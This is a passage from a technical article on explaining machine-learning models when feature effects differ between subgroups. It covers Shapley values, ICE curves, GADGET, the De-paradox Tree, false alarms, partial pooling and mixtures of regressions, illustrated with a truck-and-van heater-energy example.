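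Neither version of Shapley values solves the problem of differing effects. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two versions agree only when the features are independent. In the running example, x1, x2 and x3 are independent across the whole population, so both versions give the same scores and make the same mistake about the van. An explanation can be "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense, which means respecting the correlations between features, and still get the effects within a group wrong.

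Many users do not make these distinctions. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) suggests that people typically assume a highlighted feature has a real statistical relationship to the outcome. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Ragodos, Wang and colleagues examined 150 business papers that had applied SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the researchers clearly drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model, for instance that a feature has a positive impact on the outcome. Another 15% used ambiguous wording.

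Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions are reliable. They simulated 100 datasets with independent features and a linear rule, trained models on them, and compared the explanations with the true effects. With more than about 20 features, SHAP values generally had the right sign less than half the time. Part of this failure comes from comparing contributions with coefficients, since a feature with a positive effect should get a negative SHAP value whenever it is below its average. In a separate loan simulation, they converted contributions back into coefficients by dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. The average rank correlation with the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6. That still leaves a large gap, even though a single linear rule applied to everyone. Effects that differ between people would add another source of error.

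### Predictive effects and causal effects

A feature can also help predict an outcome without causing it. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified model, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is therefore typical both for a patient with diabetes who ate nothing and for a patient without diabetes who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. A good predictor lowers the probability of diabetes when carbohydrate intake is high, so Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score. The score correctly describes how to read the test, but it does not mean that eating carbohydrates prevents diabetes.

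Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that gives carbohydrates no importance here. It requires knowing which variables cause which, and in general this cannot be learned from the observed data alone.

Likewise, a group's effect vector describes the effect of changing a feature only if the equation for that group is causal. For example, the charge left in a truck's battery at the end of a trip might predict heater use well, because heating drains the battery, but raising that charge by starting with a fuller battery would not reduce the heating. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a model's effects also hold in the world if the features are causally independent of each other and cause the outcome.

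Switching features need particular care because some affect how a vehicle behaves, while others only indicate its group. If x3 is vehicle weight, it only indicates the group. Loading ballast into a van would move x3 towards the trucks' values and change the prediction, but the van would still respond to door openings. By contrast, the battery heater in the simulation by Ramesh Babu and colleagues did depend on the battery's starting temperature, so warming the battery before departure would keep the heater off. A gradient or a list of Shapley values could look identical in the two cases, and only knowledge of the vehicles can distinguish them.

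### Choosing the target by use

An explanation used **to audit a model** should match the fitted model. An explanation of the pooled linear model that "corrected" the van's coefficients to (0, 2, 0) would hide from the auditor that the company applies the same rule to vans and trucks. An auditor may still need information about the data to judge what the scores mean. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model can put weight on a protected attribute either because the attribute is linked to job performance or because it helps remove irrelevant variation from other features.

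**For advising a person**, the right explanation depends on whether the advice is meant to change the model's output or the outcome itself. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision needs an explanation of the bank's model. Someone who wants to avoid defaulting needs the effects for people in their own group, with evidence that these effects are causal. Advice based on the wrong explanation can be useless. According to the pooled model, sheltering the van from the cold would save 1.6 units of heater energy per unit of x1. In fact it would save nothing, while each one-unit reduction in door openings would save 2. If the features don't identify the group, the advice should include the possibilities and their probabilities. For a vehicle with no record of x3, there is an 80% chance that only the cold matters and a 20% chance that only the doors do.

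Learning about a population requires matching the effect vectors and estimating how common each group is. The average effect is enough if the question concerns a total, such as the fleet's energy budget. The best predictor's gradient can substitute for an effect vector if the features make group membership nearly certain and the fitted model is close to the best predictor in both slope and output. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using model explanations only to propose hypotheses about the data, and testing those hypotheses separately.

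## Checking whether effects differ across the data

If effects are the same everywhere, one set of coefficients is enough, so it makes sense to check for differences before fitting anything more complicated. Some checks take minutes and need only the pooled model. Others need a flexible model and a search through many ways of splitting the data, which makes them more powerful but also more likely to find differences that do not exist.

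### Errors and residuals

The company probably knows which trips came from trucks and which from vans, or at least each vehicle's depot and model year. The easiest check is to compute the pooled model's error separately for each label. In the running example, this would show that the model fits trucks well but predicts worse for vans than a constant would.

Uneven error only suggests that effects differ, because a group's outcomes may instead be noisier or have a different constant. The residuals (outcome minus prediction) help distinguish these cases. A different effect makes a group's residuals rise or fall with a feature, whereas a different constant moves their average away from zero and extra noise widens their scatter. In the running example, the residual is 0.4·x1 − 0.4·x2 for group A and 1.6·x2 − 1.6·x1 for group B. Regressing the vans' residuals on the features therefore gives coefficients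 of −1.6 for x1 and 1.6 for x2. Adding these to the pooled effect vector (1.6, 0.4, 0) gives the correct one for the vans, (0, 2, 0).

Residuals can suggest that effects differ even if the company never recorded x3, whereas the checks below all need a recorded feature that separates the groups. Both formulas depend only on the difference x1 − x2, so a plot of the residuals against that difference shows two straight lines, with slopes of 0.4 and −1.6. Noise would blur the lines, but the residuals would still scatter more widely the further apart x1 and x2 are. This pattern doesn't prove that effects differ, because the noise itself might grow with x1 − x2.

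### Trends within bins, and interaction terms

Without labels, an analyst can test each recorded feature as a possible switching feature. The search for reversals by Alipourfard and colleagues does this with little computation. It fits the trend between the outcome and one feature, sorts the cases into bins by another feature, and fits the trend again within each bin. It then averages the signs of the trends in the bins, counting a trend as zero if it is not statistically significant, and flags the pair of features if the average differs in sign from the overall trend. On data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the search flagged seven of the 110 ordered pairs formed from 11 features. For example, users who had written more answers were more likely to have a new answer accepted, but among users with the same reputation, those who had written more answers were less likely to.

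This search would miss the running example. The slope of x1 is 1.6 overall, about 2 in bins where x3 is negative, and about 0 in bins where x3 is positive. The average sign is still positive, so nothing looks reversed. Analysts should therefore compare the sizes of the slopes as well as their signs. Bin size also matters, because small bins contain too few cases and large ones may still mix groups.

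An *interaction term* does much the same within a single regression. It is usually the product of two features and lets the slope of one depend on the value of the other. Adding x1·x3 and x2·x3 to the pooled model raises its R² from 0.68 to 0.95. The slope of x1 becomes 1.09 − 0.28·x3, which is 1.94 at group A's average x3 and 0.24 at group B's. These values are close to the true slopes of 2 and 0 but don't match them exactly, because the product term changes the slope gradually while the real change is abrupt.

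Adding the second feature without a product term is not enough, for the same reason that adding a group indicator was not. In an example from Alipourfard and colleagues, the feature of interest is the time since a user's previous answer. Longer gaps went with a lower chance of acceptance for the first answer in a session, but a higher chance for later answers. About 65% of the gaps were long enough to start a new session, so a regression with one shared slope followed the trend for first answers and missed the opposite trend for later ones.

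Interaction terms are easy to test if the analyst has a few candidates in mind. But 30 features form 435 possible pairs, and a product term will miss some patterns, such as an effect that exists only at middle values of the other feature.

### The spread of individual effects

A flexible model, such as a random forest or a neural network, can learn interactions that nobody specified in advance. To see whether it has, take one case, vary one feature over a range of values, keep the other features as recorded, and plot the model's predictions. This is an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve, which *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced. The average of these curves over all cases is the older *partial dependence* curve:

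PD_j(v) = (1/n) · Σ_i f(v, other features of case i)

Here f is the model, v is the value given to feature j, and n is the number of cases. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), parallel ICE curves mean that the feature has the same effect on every prediction, while curves that diverge or cross mean that the effect depends on other features.

ICE curves describe the model, so they can only show differences that the model has learned. **A pooled linear model always has parallel ICE curves.** In the running example, every curve for x1 rises by 1.6 per unit, so the spread of the slopes is zero. The model assumes that all vehicles respond alike, so the parallel curves are not evidence that they do. Any model that adds up a separate curve for each feature also has parallel ICE curves, even if the curves it adds up are very flexible.

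For a model close to the best predictor, the slope for x1 is 2 in 80% of the cases and 0 in the rest, except in the few cases whose group is unclear. The slopes have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Splitting the cases at x3 = 0 removes nearly all of this spread, because the slopes are then about 2 on one side and 0 on the other.

The curves for x3 show each case's prediction moving from 2·x1 to 2·x2 as x3 rises. The prediction for the van at (2, 1, 3) steps down from 4 to 2, while the prediction for a vehicle with the values of x1 and x2 swapped steps up from 2 to 4. These steps cancel out on average, so the partial dependence curve for x3 is flat and x3 looks irrelevant.

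Parallel curves from a flexible model are better evidence of uniform effects than parallel curves from a linear one, but they are not proof. In simulations for *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), random forests several times failed to capture interactions, so comparing at least two kinds of model is worthwhile.

### GADGET

ICE curves show that an effect varies, but not which feature it varies with. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for that feature. Its method, GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), splits the cases into regions where the curves are as similar as possible.

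The user chooses the features whose effects matter and the features on which the method may split. GADGET computes an ICE curve for each case and each feature of interest, then subtracts the curve's own average. This matters because two curves can lie at different heights merely because other features shift the whole prediction, which has nothing to do with the effect under study. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the remaining differences between curves come only from interactions. The heterogeneity of feature j in a region is

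R_j = Σ_v Σ_i [h_i(v) − average of h(v)]²

where h_i(v) is the centred curve of case i at the value v, and the sums run over the cases in the region and a grid of values.

For five vehicles from the running example, four from group A and one from group B, we evaluate the centred curves at x1 = −1, 0 and 1. At x1 = 1, the curves have the values 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, with an average of 1.6. The squared distances from this average add up to 4 · 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2. The sum is also 3.2 at x1 = −1, and it is 0 at x1 = 0, where all the curves meet, so R is 6.4.

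GADGET then tries splitting the data at each threshold of every allowed feature. For each split, it adds up the heterogeneity on both sides over all the features of interest, and it keeps the split with the smallest total. Splitting the five vehicles at x3 = 0 separates the van from the trucks and reduces R from 6.4 to zero. GADGET repeats the search inside each new region. If the user allows splits on every feature involved in an interaction, enough splits will remove all the heterogeneity.

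In practice, splitting should stop earlier. GADGET stops at a maximum depth, at a minimum number of cases per region, or when a split removes too little heterogeneity compared with the previous split. The user sets this last limit with a parameter γ. If γ is 0.2 and the previous split removed 90% of the original heterogeneity, the next must remove at least 18%. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a depth of 3 to 6 and a γ between 0.1 and 0.25.

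Herbinger and colleagues also provide a permutation procedure, PINT, for deciding beforehand which features to include. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases, which breaks every link between features and outcome but leaves the correlations between features intact. It then refits the model and measures each feature's heterogeneity again. After 100 or 200 rounds, PINT keeps a feature only if its heterogeneity in the real data exceeds about 95% of its values in the shuffled data. They do not call this a formal test, because the shuffled data contain no effects at all, and data can have effects without having interactions.

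Their main simulation resembles the running example. The outcome rises by 3 per unit of x1 when x3 is positive and falls by 3 when it is not, and x3 also has a direct effect. A neural network learned this from 500 cases, and its partial dependence curve for x1 was nearly flat. GADGET split the data at x3 = −0.003, which removed 99% of the heterogeneity.

Correlated features made the task harder. With 1,000 cases and correlations of up to 0.7 between x1 and x3, GADGET split first on x3 in all 30 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.9, it did so in only 70% of repetitions when it measured individual effects with ICE curves from a neural network, compared with 97% with Shapley values and 100% with *accumulated local effects* (ALE). ALE divides a feature's range into narrow intervals and records how much the prediction for each case changes from one end of its interval to the other, so no case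 has to take a value far from its own.

In another simulation, the slope of x1 depended on x3, then on x4 or x5, and in one branch also on x2. After correctly splitting on x3 first, GADGET continued to the next level in about 90% of the repetitions when it explained a boosted-tree model with ICE curves. With Shapley values, it did so in 87% when it recomputed the values in each region, but in only 10% when it reused the original values. Shapley values divide an interaction among all the features involved, so complex interactions affect each feature's scores less.

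PINT mostly worked as intended. In 1,000 repetitions with an outcome of pure noise, it flagged each feature about 5% of the time. In a harder simulation, x1 interacted with x2, x3 was nearly a copy of x2, and x4 was irrelevant. GADGET split only on x1 and x2 when used with PINT, but on its own it also split on x3 and sometimes on x4. PINT can fail if a correlated feature makes the pattern easier to learn. When the outcome depended on x1·exp(x2) and x3 was almost equal to exp(x2), the model tended to learn an interaction with x3 instead of x2, and PINT flagged x3 too often.

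### Bike rentals in Effector

Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) present *Effector*, a Python package for this kind of analysis. They demonstrate it on a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals in 2011 and 2012 from 11 features. On test data, the network's typical error was about 54 rentals, compared with a standard deviation of 181 in the rentals.

Effector gives each feature two scores in the units of the outcome. Importance measures how much the feature's average curve varies, and heterogeneity measures how far the individual curves lie from that average. For x1 in the running example, the scores would be 1.6 and 0.8. In the bike data, the hour of the day scored highest on both, with an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96.

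Effector first splits the effect of hour by whether the day is a working day. On working days the network predicts peaks at the two commuting times, and on other days a single peak for leisure rides. Effector then splits non-working days by temperature, since leisure riders want warm weather, and working days by year, since the service grew. Heterogeneity falls from 96 to 55 rentals, so more than half of it remains, and even within each of the four regions a single curve describes any particular hour only roughly.

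Herbinger and colleagues also analysed bike rentals, but with a random forest and ALE. GADGET likewise split the data on working day. When they let it split on temperature too, it divided the working days by temperature, but not the non-working days. Their model did not use the year as a feature, which may explain part of the difference. The split on working day seems robust, since it appeared with two models and two measures of effect, but the finer splits depend more on how the analysis is done.

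Effector keeps a split only if it helps reproduce the network's predictions. The sum of one average curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance in those predictions. Splitting the effect of hour adds 18.7 percentage points and splitting the effect of temperature adds another 1.1, for a total of 90.2% after rounding. Splitting the effect of working day would add 5.5 points by itself, but Effector rejects it as redundant because the split of hour already accounts for the same interaction. This avoids counting one difference several times, but it does not show that the difference exists outside the model, because the 90.2% refers to the network's predictions and not to actual rentals.

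### De-paradox Tree

A trend can change after a split even when effects don't differ, as in the earlier example where two groups had the same slope but different constants. Teng and Lin's De-paradox Tree tries to separate this kind of confounding from differing effects by looking for them in two stages. It studies the effect of one treatment, such as a training programme, on one outcome.

The first stage splits the data without using the outcome, so that treated and untreated people in each region are as alike as possible in their other features. It measures this with a "kernel distance", which compares how similar people are within each group with how similar they are between the two groups. If the treatment is unrelated to the other features, this stage should make no splits.

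The second stage checks for differing effects within each balanced region. It compares the average outcome if everyone in the region received the same treatment with the average outcome if only one part of the region received it. Nobody is observed both with and without the treatment, so the method estimates the missing outcomes using models of the outcome and of the chance of treatment. It trains the models for each person on folds that exclude that person. A split at this stage indicates that the treatment helps one part of the region and harms the other.

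In the job-training data, the tree split first on whether people were Black and then, among Black people, on their 1974 earnings. The second stage made no further splits. The overall estimate was slightly negative, at −0.142 on a transformed scale, but the estimates in the three regions were all positive, at 1.177, 0.875 and 0.229. Teng and Lin conclude that confounding caused the reversal. The confidence intervals of all four estimates include zero, so these data alone are weak evidence that the programme helped anyone.

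Data from an online Python course gave the opposite pattern. Overall, studying more code examples had almost no association with quiz accuracy (0.008). The first stage made no splits, and the second separated students by their early quiz results and then by how fast they went through the examples. Among 59 students who had low early scores and worked slowly, the effect was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.40. Among 79 faster students with low early scores, it was 0.04. The tree used the same students to form these groups and to estimate their effects, so the interval is probably too narrow.

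Teng and Lin also altered data on 180,002 voters so that they knew which features should appear in the tree. In the versions with medium and strong alterations, the De-paradox Tree split on all four correct features, while a combination of two existing methods missed some.

The second stage looks for effects in opposite directions, so it can miss effects that differ only in size. Suppose x1 in the running example were a yes-or-no treatment that raised the outcome by 2 in group A and had no effect in group B. Treating everyone would give the same average outcome as treating only group A, so the method would gain nothing by separating the groups and would do so only by chance. GADGET suits such a case better. Teng and Lin add that their method cannot correct for confounders missing from the data, that small changes in the data can alter the tree, and that users must exclude features that the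 treatment and the outcome both influence.

### False alarms

A split can reduce heterogeneity even when it uses a feature that has nothing to do with the groups, because distances from two averages are never larger in total than distances from one. For example, if such a feature divides the five vehicles above into two trucks on one side and two trucks and the van on the other, R falls from 6.4 to 5.3. To tell whether a split is useful, one has to check whether the improvement carries over to *held-out data*, meaning cases set aside before fitting the model and choosing the split.

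**Correlated features** cause false alarms because an ICE curve may require the model to extrapolate. If cold weather and cold batteries nearly always occur together, a curve for temperature will include predictions for a freezing day with a warm battery, although the training data contain hardly any such trips. The typical sign is curves that run close together where there are data and fan out where there are none. This happened in Herbinger and colleagues' simulation when x1 and x3 were highly correlated. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons* found that tree-based models, especially random forests, could also produce artificial interactions, which became more common and more severe as correlation rose.

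Held-out data can be used to test whether the interactions help predict real outcomes. If a regression without interactions predicts the held-out cases as well as the forest does, there is little reason to believe in the forest's interactions. Held-out data cannot confirm what the curves do in the empty areas, because they contain few cases there too. Refitting the model on another part of the data can help identify extrapolated curves, which often change shape, while well-supported ones stay similar. ALE avoids most of this extrapolation.

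Held-out data are less helpful when a split uses a feature that is merely correlated with the one that changes the effect. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) notes that an interaction with one feature also raises the heterogeneity associated with features correlated with it, so a search may split on a correlated feature instead. If weight and wheelbase both separate trucks from vans, splits on either will predict well on new trips, and an analyst who correctly concludes that effects differ could still attribute the difference to the wrong feature.

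**Small samples** can produce extreme estimates by chance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the feature has a standard deviation of 1, and two regions contain 25 cases each. Even if the true slopes are identical, the estimated slopes will differ by more than 1.1 about one time in twenty. A flexible model can learn this chance difference, and its ICE curves will then diverge. Slopes estimated on held-out cases move back towards each other. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) searches for subpopulations in which two groups' outcomes differ, and requires each one to cover a reasonable share of the data because findings from small subpopulations often do not generalise.

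**Many candidate splits** make it likely that at least one will look good by luck. With 20 independent candidates and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A real search may compare hundreds of thresholds, though neighbouring ones are not independent. A lucky split typically beats the runner-up by very little and loses to a different feature or threshold when the search is repeated on resampled data. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) shows how the choice of measure can add to the problem. It fitted a random forest to 1,000 simulated cases and scored every pair of features with the H-statistic, which measures how much of a joint effect is due to interaction. When the scores were expressed as proportions, many pairs of pure noise features appeared to interact strongly. Most of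 these interactions disappeared when the scores measured absolute size instead.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* proposes a visual test for false alarms. The analyst simulates data in which the features do not interact, makes ICE plots from them, and hides the real plot among these. With 20 plots, including the real one, someone guessing will pick the real one 5% of the time. Unlike PINT's shuffled data, the simulated data still contain each feature's separate effect, which makes the comparison more realistic.

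The test has to use the held-out outcomes, because a model that has learned a false interaction will also apply it to new cases, and its ICE curves will diverge there too. In the running example, an analyst could use one half of the trips to find the split at x3 = 0 and fit a separate regression on each side, then predict the other half. The R² on those trips would be above 0.99, compared with 0.68 for the single regression. A split on an irrelevant feature would leave R² at about 0.68, or slightly lower if the regressions were fitted to few cases.

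## Fitting one model for everyone or one for each group

If held-out trips confirm that effects differ, the analyst has to decide how much of the model the groups should share. One flexible model can learn every group's effects. If the analyst knows the groups, each can have its own model. Otherwise, the analyst can cluster the cases and fit a model to each cluster, or fit a mixture of regressions, which estimates the groups and their effects together. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) treat a single model and fully separate models as extremes, and consider neither adequate in general.

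### One flexible model

A flexible model is the easiest choice because nobody has to define the groups. If x3 is recorded and there are enough trips, a neural network should give the right gradient for the van at (2, 1, 3). If there are few van trips, it may apply the trucks' pattern to the vans.

If the company knows which trips came from vans, it can give the model that label as an extra feature. However, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) show in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that adding group attributes can make predictions worse for some of the groups that supply them. In one of their examples, adding age and sex improved the detection of sleep apnoea overall but led to more errors for older women and younger men.

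Explanations can also change when accuracy does not. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) describe a model that already detects pneumonia perfectly from chest X-rays. If it also receives the white blood cell count, its predictions stay the same, but the explanation divides the importance between the X-ray and the cell count. They judge explanations by how much the prediction changes when the top features are removed or when only those features are kept, so their results concern fidelity to the model rather than to the effect vector. But the example shows why accuracy alone can't determine which model to explain.

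A single model can also adapt over time. In an online-learning study of one truck, Fan and colleagues updated a neural network as new measurements arrived, which reduced its average error by up to 30% compared with a network that stayed fixed after training. An explanation of such a model applies only to the version that made the prediction.

### Separate models for known groups

If the labels are reliable, the company can fit one regression to the trucks and another to the vans. A single regression gives the same coefficients if it includes the label and its product with each feature.

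Groups that respond in the same way can still have different coefficients. Suppose heater energy equals the square of coldness at every depot. A straight line fitted at a depot where coldness is normally distributed around 1 has a slope of 2, while at a depot where it is normally distributed around 3 the slope is 6. One curved model would fit the trips from both depots. *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings* (Behrens, 2026) addresses this problem for medical studies at several sites by fitting local regressions at each site and comparing their coefficients for similar patients. If the coefficients agree, the sites differ only in which patients they treat, and one non-linear model may be enough.

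### How large a difference justifies splitting

Separate models have less data each, so their coefficients are noisier. Suppose the outcomes in the running example have noise with a variance of 4, and the company has 80 truck trips and 20 van trips. When the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly the noise's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. For the vans, this is 2/√20, or about 0.45. (Allowing for the constant and the other features raises it to about 0.52.)

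The pooled model's coefficients for x1 and x2 are each wrong by 1.6 for the vans, before counting its sampling error of about 0.25. Separate fits are clearly better here. They also help the trucks, because the standard error of the trucks' separate fit, 0.22, is smaller than the pooled model's error of 0.4 for them.

Small differences reverse the verdict. Suppose the groups differ in only one coefficient, by an amount d. The pooled estimate is then off by 0.8·d for the vans, because the trucks supply 80% of the cases. Its sampling variance is about 4/100 = 0.04, compared with 4/20 = 0.2 for a separate fit. The two have equal mean squared error when

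0.64·d² + 0.04 = 0.2

which gives d = 0.5. The same calculation for the trucks, 0.04·d² + 0.04 = 0.05, also gives 0.5. This is no coincidence, since 0.5 is the standard error of the estimated difference between the groups, √(4/20 + 4/80). Pooling is more accurate for both groups if the true difference is smaller than that, and splitting is more accurate for both if it is larger.

A significance test is therefore too strict a criterion for fitting separate models. At the 5% level, it requires an estimated difference of at least about 1. If the true difference were 0.8, the test would miss it about two times in three, even though pooling would give the vans a typical error of 0.67, compared with 0.45 for separate models.

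Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, derive the general version for forecasts. The average squared error of pooled forecasts minus that of separate ones equals a term for ignored heterogeneity minus a term for estimation error. The estimation term shrinks as each unit's history gets longer, but the heterogeneity term remains, so separate models eventually have the lower average error. The results also apply to groups known in advance, such as industries.

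It can be hard to check whether splitting helped. Cornelis and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate of tests for whether a personalised model benefits every group. The bound depends on group sizes, the number of personal attributes and the size of the benefit sought. In some of the real datasets they examined, no test could reliably detect the gains.

### Partial pooling

The analyst can also take a weighted average of the separate and pooled estimates, which is called *partial pooling*. In the example with one differing coefficient, the best weight on the separate estimate is

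d² / (d² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the difference, here 0.5. If d is zero, the formula pools completely. If d is 0.5, it gives each estimate half the weight, and the typical error for the vans falls from 0.45 to 0.35. With a difference of 2, as in the running example, the separate estimate gets 94% of the weight. The vans' coefficients would then average about (0.09, 1.91, 0), so a little of the trucks' effect remains in their explanations.

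The true d is unknown, so the analyst has to estimate it. With many groups, the analyst can measure how much the separate estimates vary and subtract the variation that noise alone would produce. *Empirical Bayes* methods use this idea to pull groups with short or noisy records more strongly towards the average. With only two groups, the analyst has just one observed difference per coefficient from which to estimate d.

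Pesaran and colleagues tested these methods on house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas. Separate models gave the worst forecasts in more than half of the areas, and pooling reduced the average squared error by 8%. Empirical Bayes and combined forecasts beat the separate models in over 90% of areas. In forecasts for 187 categories of consumer prices, separate models were worst in 44% of categories and pooling in 40%. Empirical Bayes beat the separate models in 98% and was never the worst.

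These results are about forecasts and may not fully apply to explanations. Slope errors have little effect on a forecast when the features are near their averages, and in those cases pooling lost its advantage over separate models in the house-price data.

Some methods even give every case its own coefficients. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) cites Lengerich, Aragam and Xing, who applied "personalized regression" to cancer data in 2018. Each case has only one outcome, which cannot determine several coefficients, so any such method has to use data from other cases. Bi and colleagues describe a general approach that adds a penalty to the prediction error when coefficients that should be similar differ. The result depends on which cases the penalty ties together. In the running example, tying vehicles with similar x3 would work, but tying those with similar x1 and x2 would mix vans with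 trucks.

### Clustering first

Without labels, the analyst can try to find the groups by clustering. The *k-means* algorithm divides cases into a chosen number of clusters so that the features vary as little as possible within each cluster, regardless of how those features affect the outcome.

In the running example, k-means with two clusters would split the data at x3 = 0 and recover the groups almost perfectly. It would not recover them if the data also contained two nearly identical measures of trip length, normally distributed and unrelated to vehicle type. After all features are scaled to a variance of 1, splitting on x3 removes 0.85 units of variance, while splitting trip length at its average removes 0.64 from each copy, or 1.27 in total. K-means would therefore separate short trips from long ones. Both clusters would still contain 80% trucks, and both regressions would return (1.6,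 0.4, 0) again.

Fan and colleagues tested a method they call fleet-based regression, which clusters the data and fits a separate model to each cluster. It assigns a new case to the matching cluster and uses that cluster's model to make the prediction.

Their artificial data, in which the slopes within the sub-populations differ from the overall trend, have ten features, named x0 to x9 (no relation to the running example). The feature x0 generates the outcome. Three features are linear functions of x0, three are quadratic functions of it, and x7, x8 and x9 are random noise. The study compared three types of model, using four-fold cross-validation:

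| | Mean squared error, one model | Mean squared error, model per cluster | R², one model | R², model per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 113.9 | 4.0 | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| Ridge regression | 132.7 | 2.0 | 0.894 | 0.998 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 116.0 | 4.1 | 0.907 | 0.995 |

Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, went from worst to best after the split, as expected when each sub-population follows a straight line.

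The misleading LIME explanation mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. For one test case, the global random forest's explanation ranked the irrelevant x7 first and x0, which generates the outcome, eighth. With the forest trained on that case's cluster, x7 fell to eighth and x0 rose to fourth. However, the top five scores in the global ranking were close, all between 0.38 and 0.46. Averaged over the test cases, the three irrelevant features had the lowest scores even under the global model, although the gap was much clearer under the cluster models. The case that ranked x7 first therefore seems to be unusually bad.

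Fan and colleagues also measured consistency by averaging the distance between the LIME scores of every pair of cases in a cluster. The average was much smaller for the cluster models.

The data from the 62 electric trucks had no known effects to compare with. The study tried both the experts' four fleets and five k-means clusters, and obtained these R² values for heater energy:

| | One model | Four expert fleets | Five k-means clusters |
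|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Ridge regression | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The difference between the two ways of splitting was not statistically significant for the best model, the random forest. Both produced more consistent explanations than the global model.

### How far the truck study supports splitting

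Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the artificial data to benefit from splitting. The results show that splitting can help a great deal, but not how often real populations resemble that data.

The nearest-neighbour results also make it unclear where the gain came from. The nearest-neighbour model averages the outcomes of the five most similar training cases. Clusters formed by k-means are compact, so a case's nearest neighbours almost always belong to its own cluster, and searching only that cluster should hardly change the prediction. Yet the squared error fell from 116 to 4. Scaling the features differently for clustering and prediction could explain some of this, but not why the random forest, which is unaffected by scaling, improved just as much. The clusters probably carried information that the global models lacked, such as the outcomes or the true sub-populations. If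 so, the cluster models would do worse on new cases, for which that information is missing.

The expert fleets are more convincing, because a company knows a truck's fleet before the trip starts. But only the split models used the fleet label in the comparison. A global random forest with the label as a feature might have closed much of the gap. Trips by the same truck could also have appeared in both the training and test data, which may have inflated the scores. A 2024 follow-up by Fan, Nowaczyk and colleagues, *Evaluating Multi-task Curriculum Learning for Forecasting Energy Consumption in Electric Heavy-duty Vehicles*, kept all data from each driving session in the same fold. Holding out whole trucks would be a stricter test.

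The importance scores are also hard to interpret. Since x1 to x6 are functions of x0, a forest can use almost any of the seven to predict the outcome, and how it divides importance among them is partly arbitrary. Fan and colleagues expected the seven scores to be similar and considered the global model's peaks at x1 and x3 hard to justify, but those peaks could reflect which of the seven features the trees happened to use. A fairer test would compare the total score of the seven with the total for the three irrelevant features. The drop in x7's rank is better evidence than the rise in x0's.

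Finally, consistent explanations can be wrong. The pooled linear model in the running example has the same gradient for every van, so its explanations are perfectly consistent, but they all identify the wrong feature.

### Mixtures of regressions

A *mixture of regressions* looks for groups of cases that follow the same regression, instead of cases with similar features. The usual way to fit one is *expectation-maximisation* (EM). The analyst chooses the number of groups and starting values for each group's share π_k, constant a_k, effect vector β_k and noise variance σ_k². The algorithm then repeats two steps:

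1. **Compute group probabilities.** For each case i, the probability of group k is proportional to π_k · N(y_i; a_k + β_k·x_i, σ_k²), where N is the height at y_i of a normal curve centred on the group's prediction. The probabilities for each case add up to 1.
2. **Refit the regressions.** For each group, weighted least squares chooses a_k and β_k to minimise Σ_i p_ik · (y_i − a_k − β_k·x_i)², where p_ik is the probability from step 1. The new noise variance is the weighted average of the squared errors, as in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Gaussian Cluster Weighted Models* (2012), and the new share is the average of p_ik over all cases.

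The algorithm stops when the estimates settle. For example, suppose the company recorded x1, x2 and the noise-free outcome, but not x3. We start with coefficients of (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), equal shares and an assumed noise variance of 1. For a van with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, these coefficients predict 3.5 and 2.5. The actual outcome is 2, so the van has a 0.73 probability of belonging to the second group. A truck with the same features has an outcome of 4, so it has a 0.73 probability of belonging to the first. Refitting on the whole population, weighted by these probabilities, moves the coefficients to about (1.97, 0.03) and (0.44, 1.56), and further rounds bring them towards the true (2, 0) and (0, 2).

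This works because the outcomes contain information that is lost when a single prediction averages them. Among vehicles with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the average outcome is 3.6, but the mixture can separate the two actual outcomes, 4 and 2.

EM's result can depend on its starting values. If both regressions start with the same coefficients and noise variance, every case gets the same group probabilities, and both regressions end up at the pooled solution. Analysts therefore run EM from several different starts. Convergence is not evidence that the groups exist. Ghosh (2026), in *Expectation Maximization (EM) Converges for General Agnostic Mixtures*, proves that a version of EM converges quickly without any assumption about how the data arose. In that setting, the algorithm fits a chosen number of regressions as well as it can.

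### Assigning a new case

Step 1 uses the outcome, which is unknown before a trip. With x3 missing, only the group shares remain, so the mixture assigns every new vehicle an 80% chance of being a truck, however accurately it has estimated both effect vectors.

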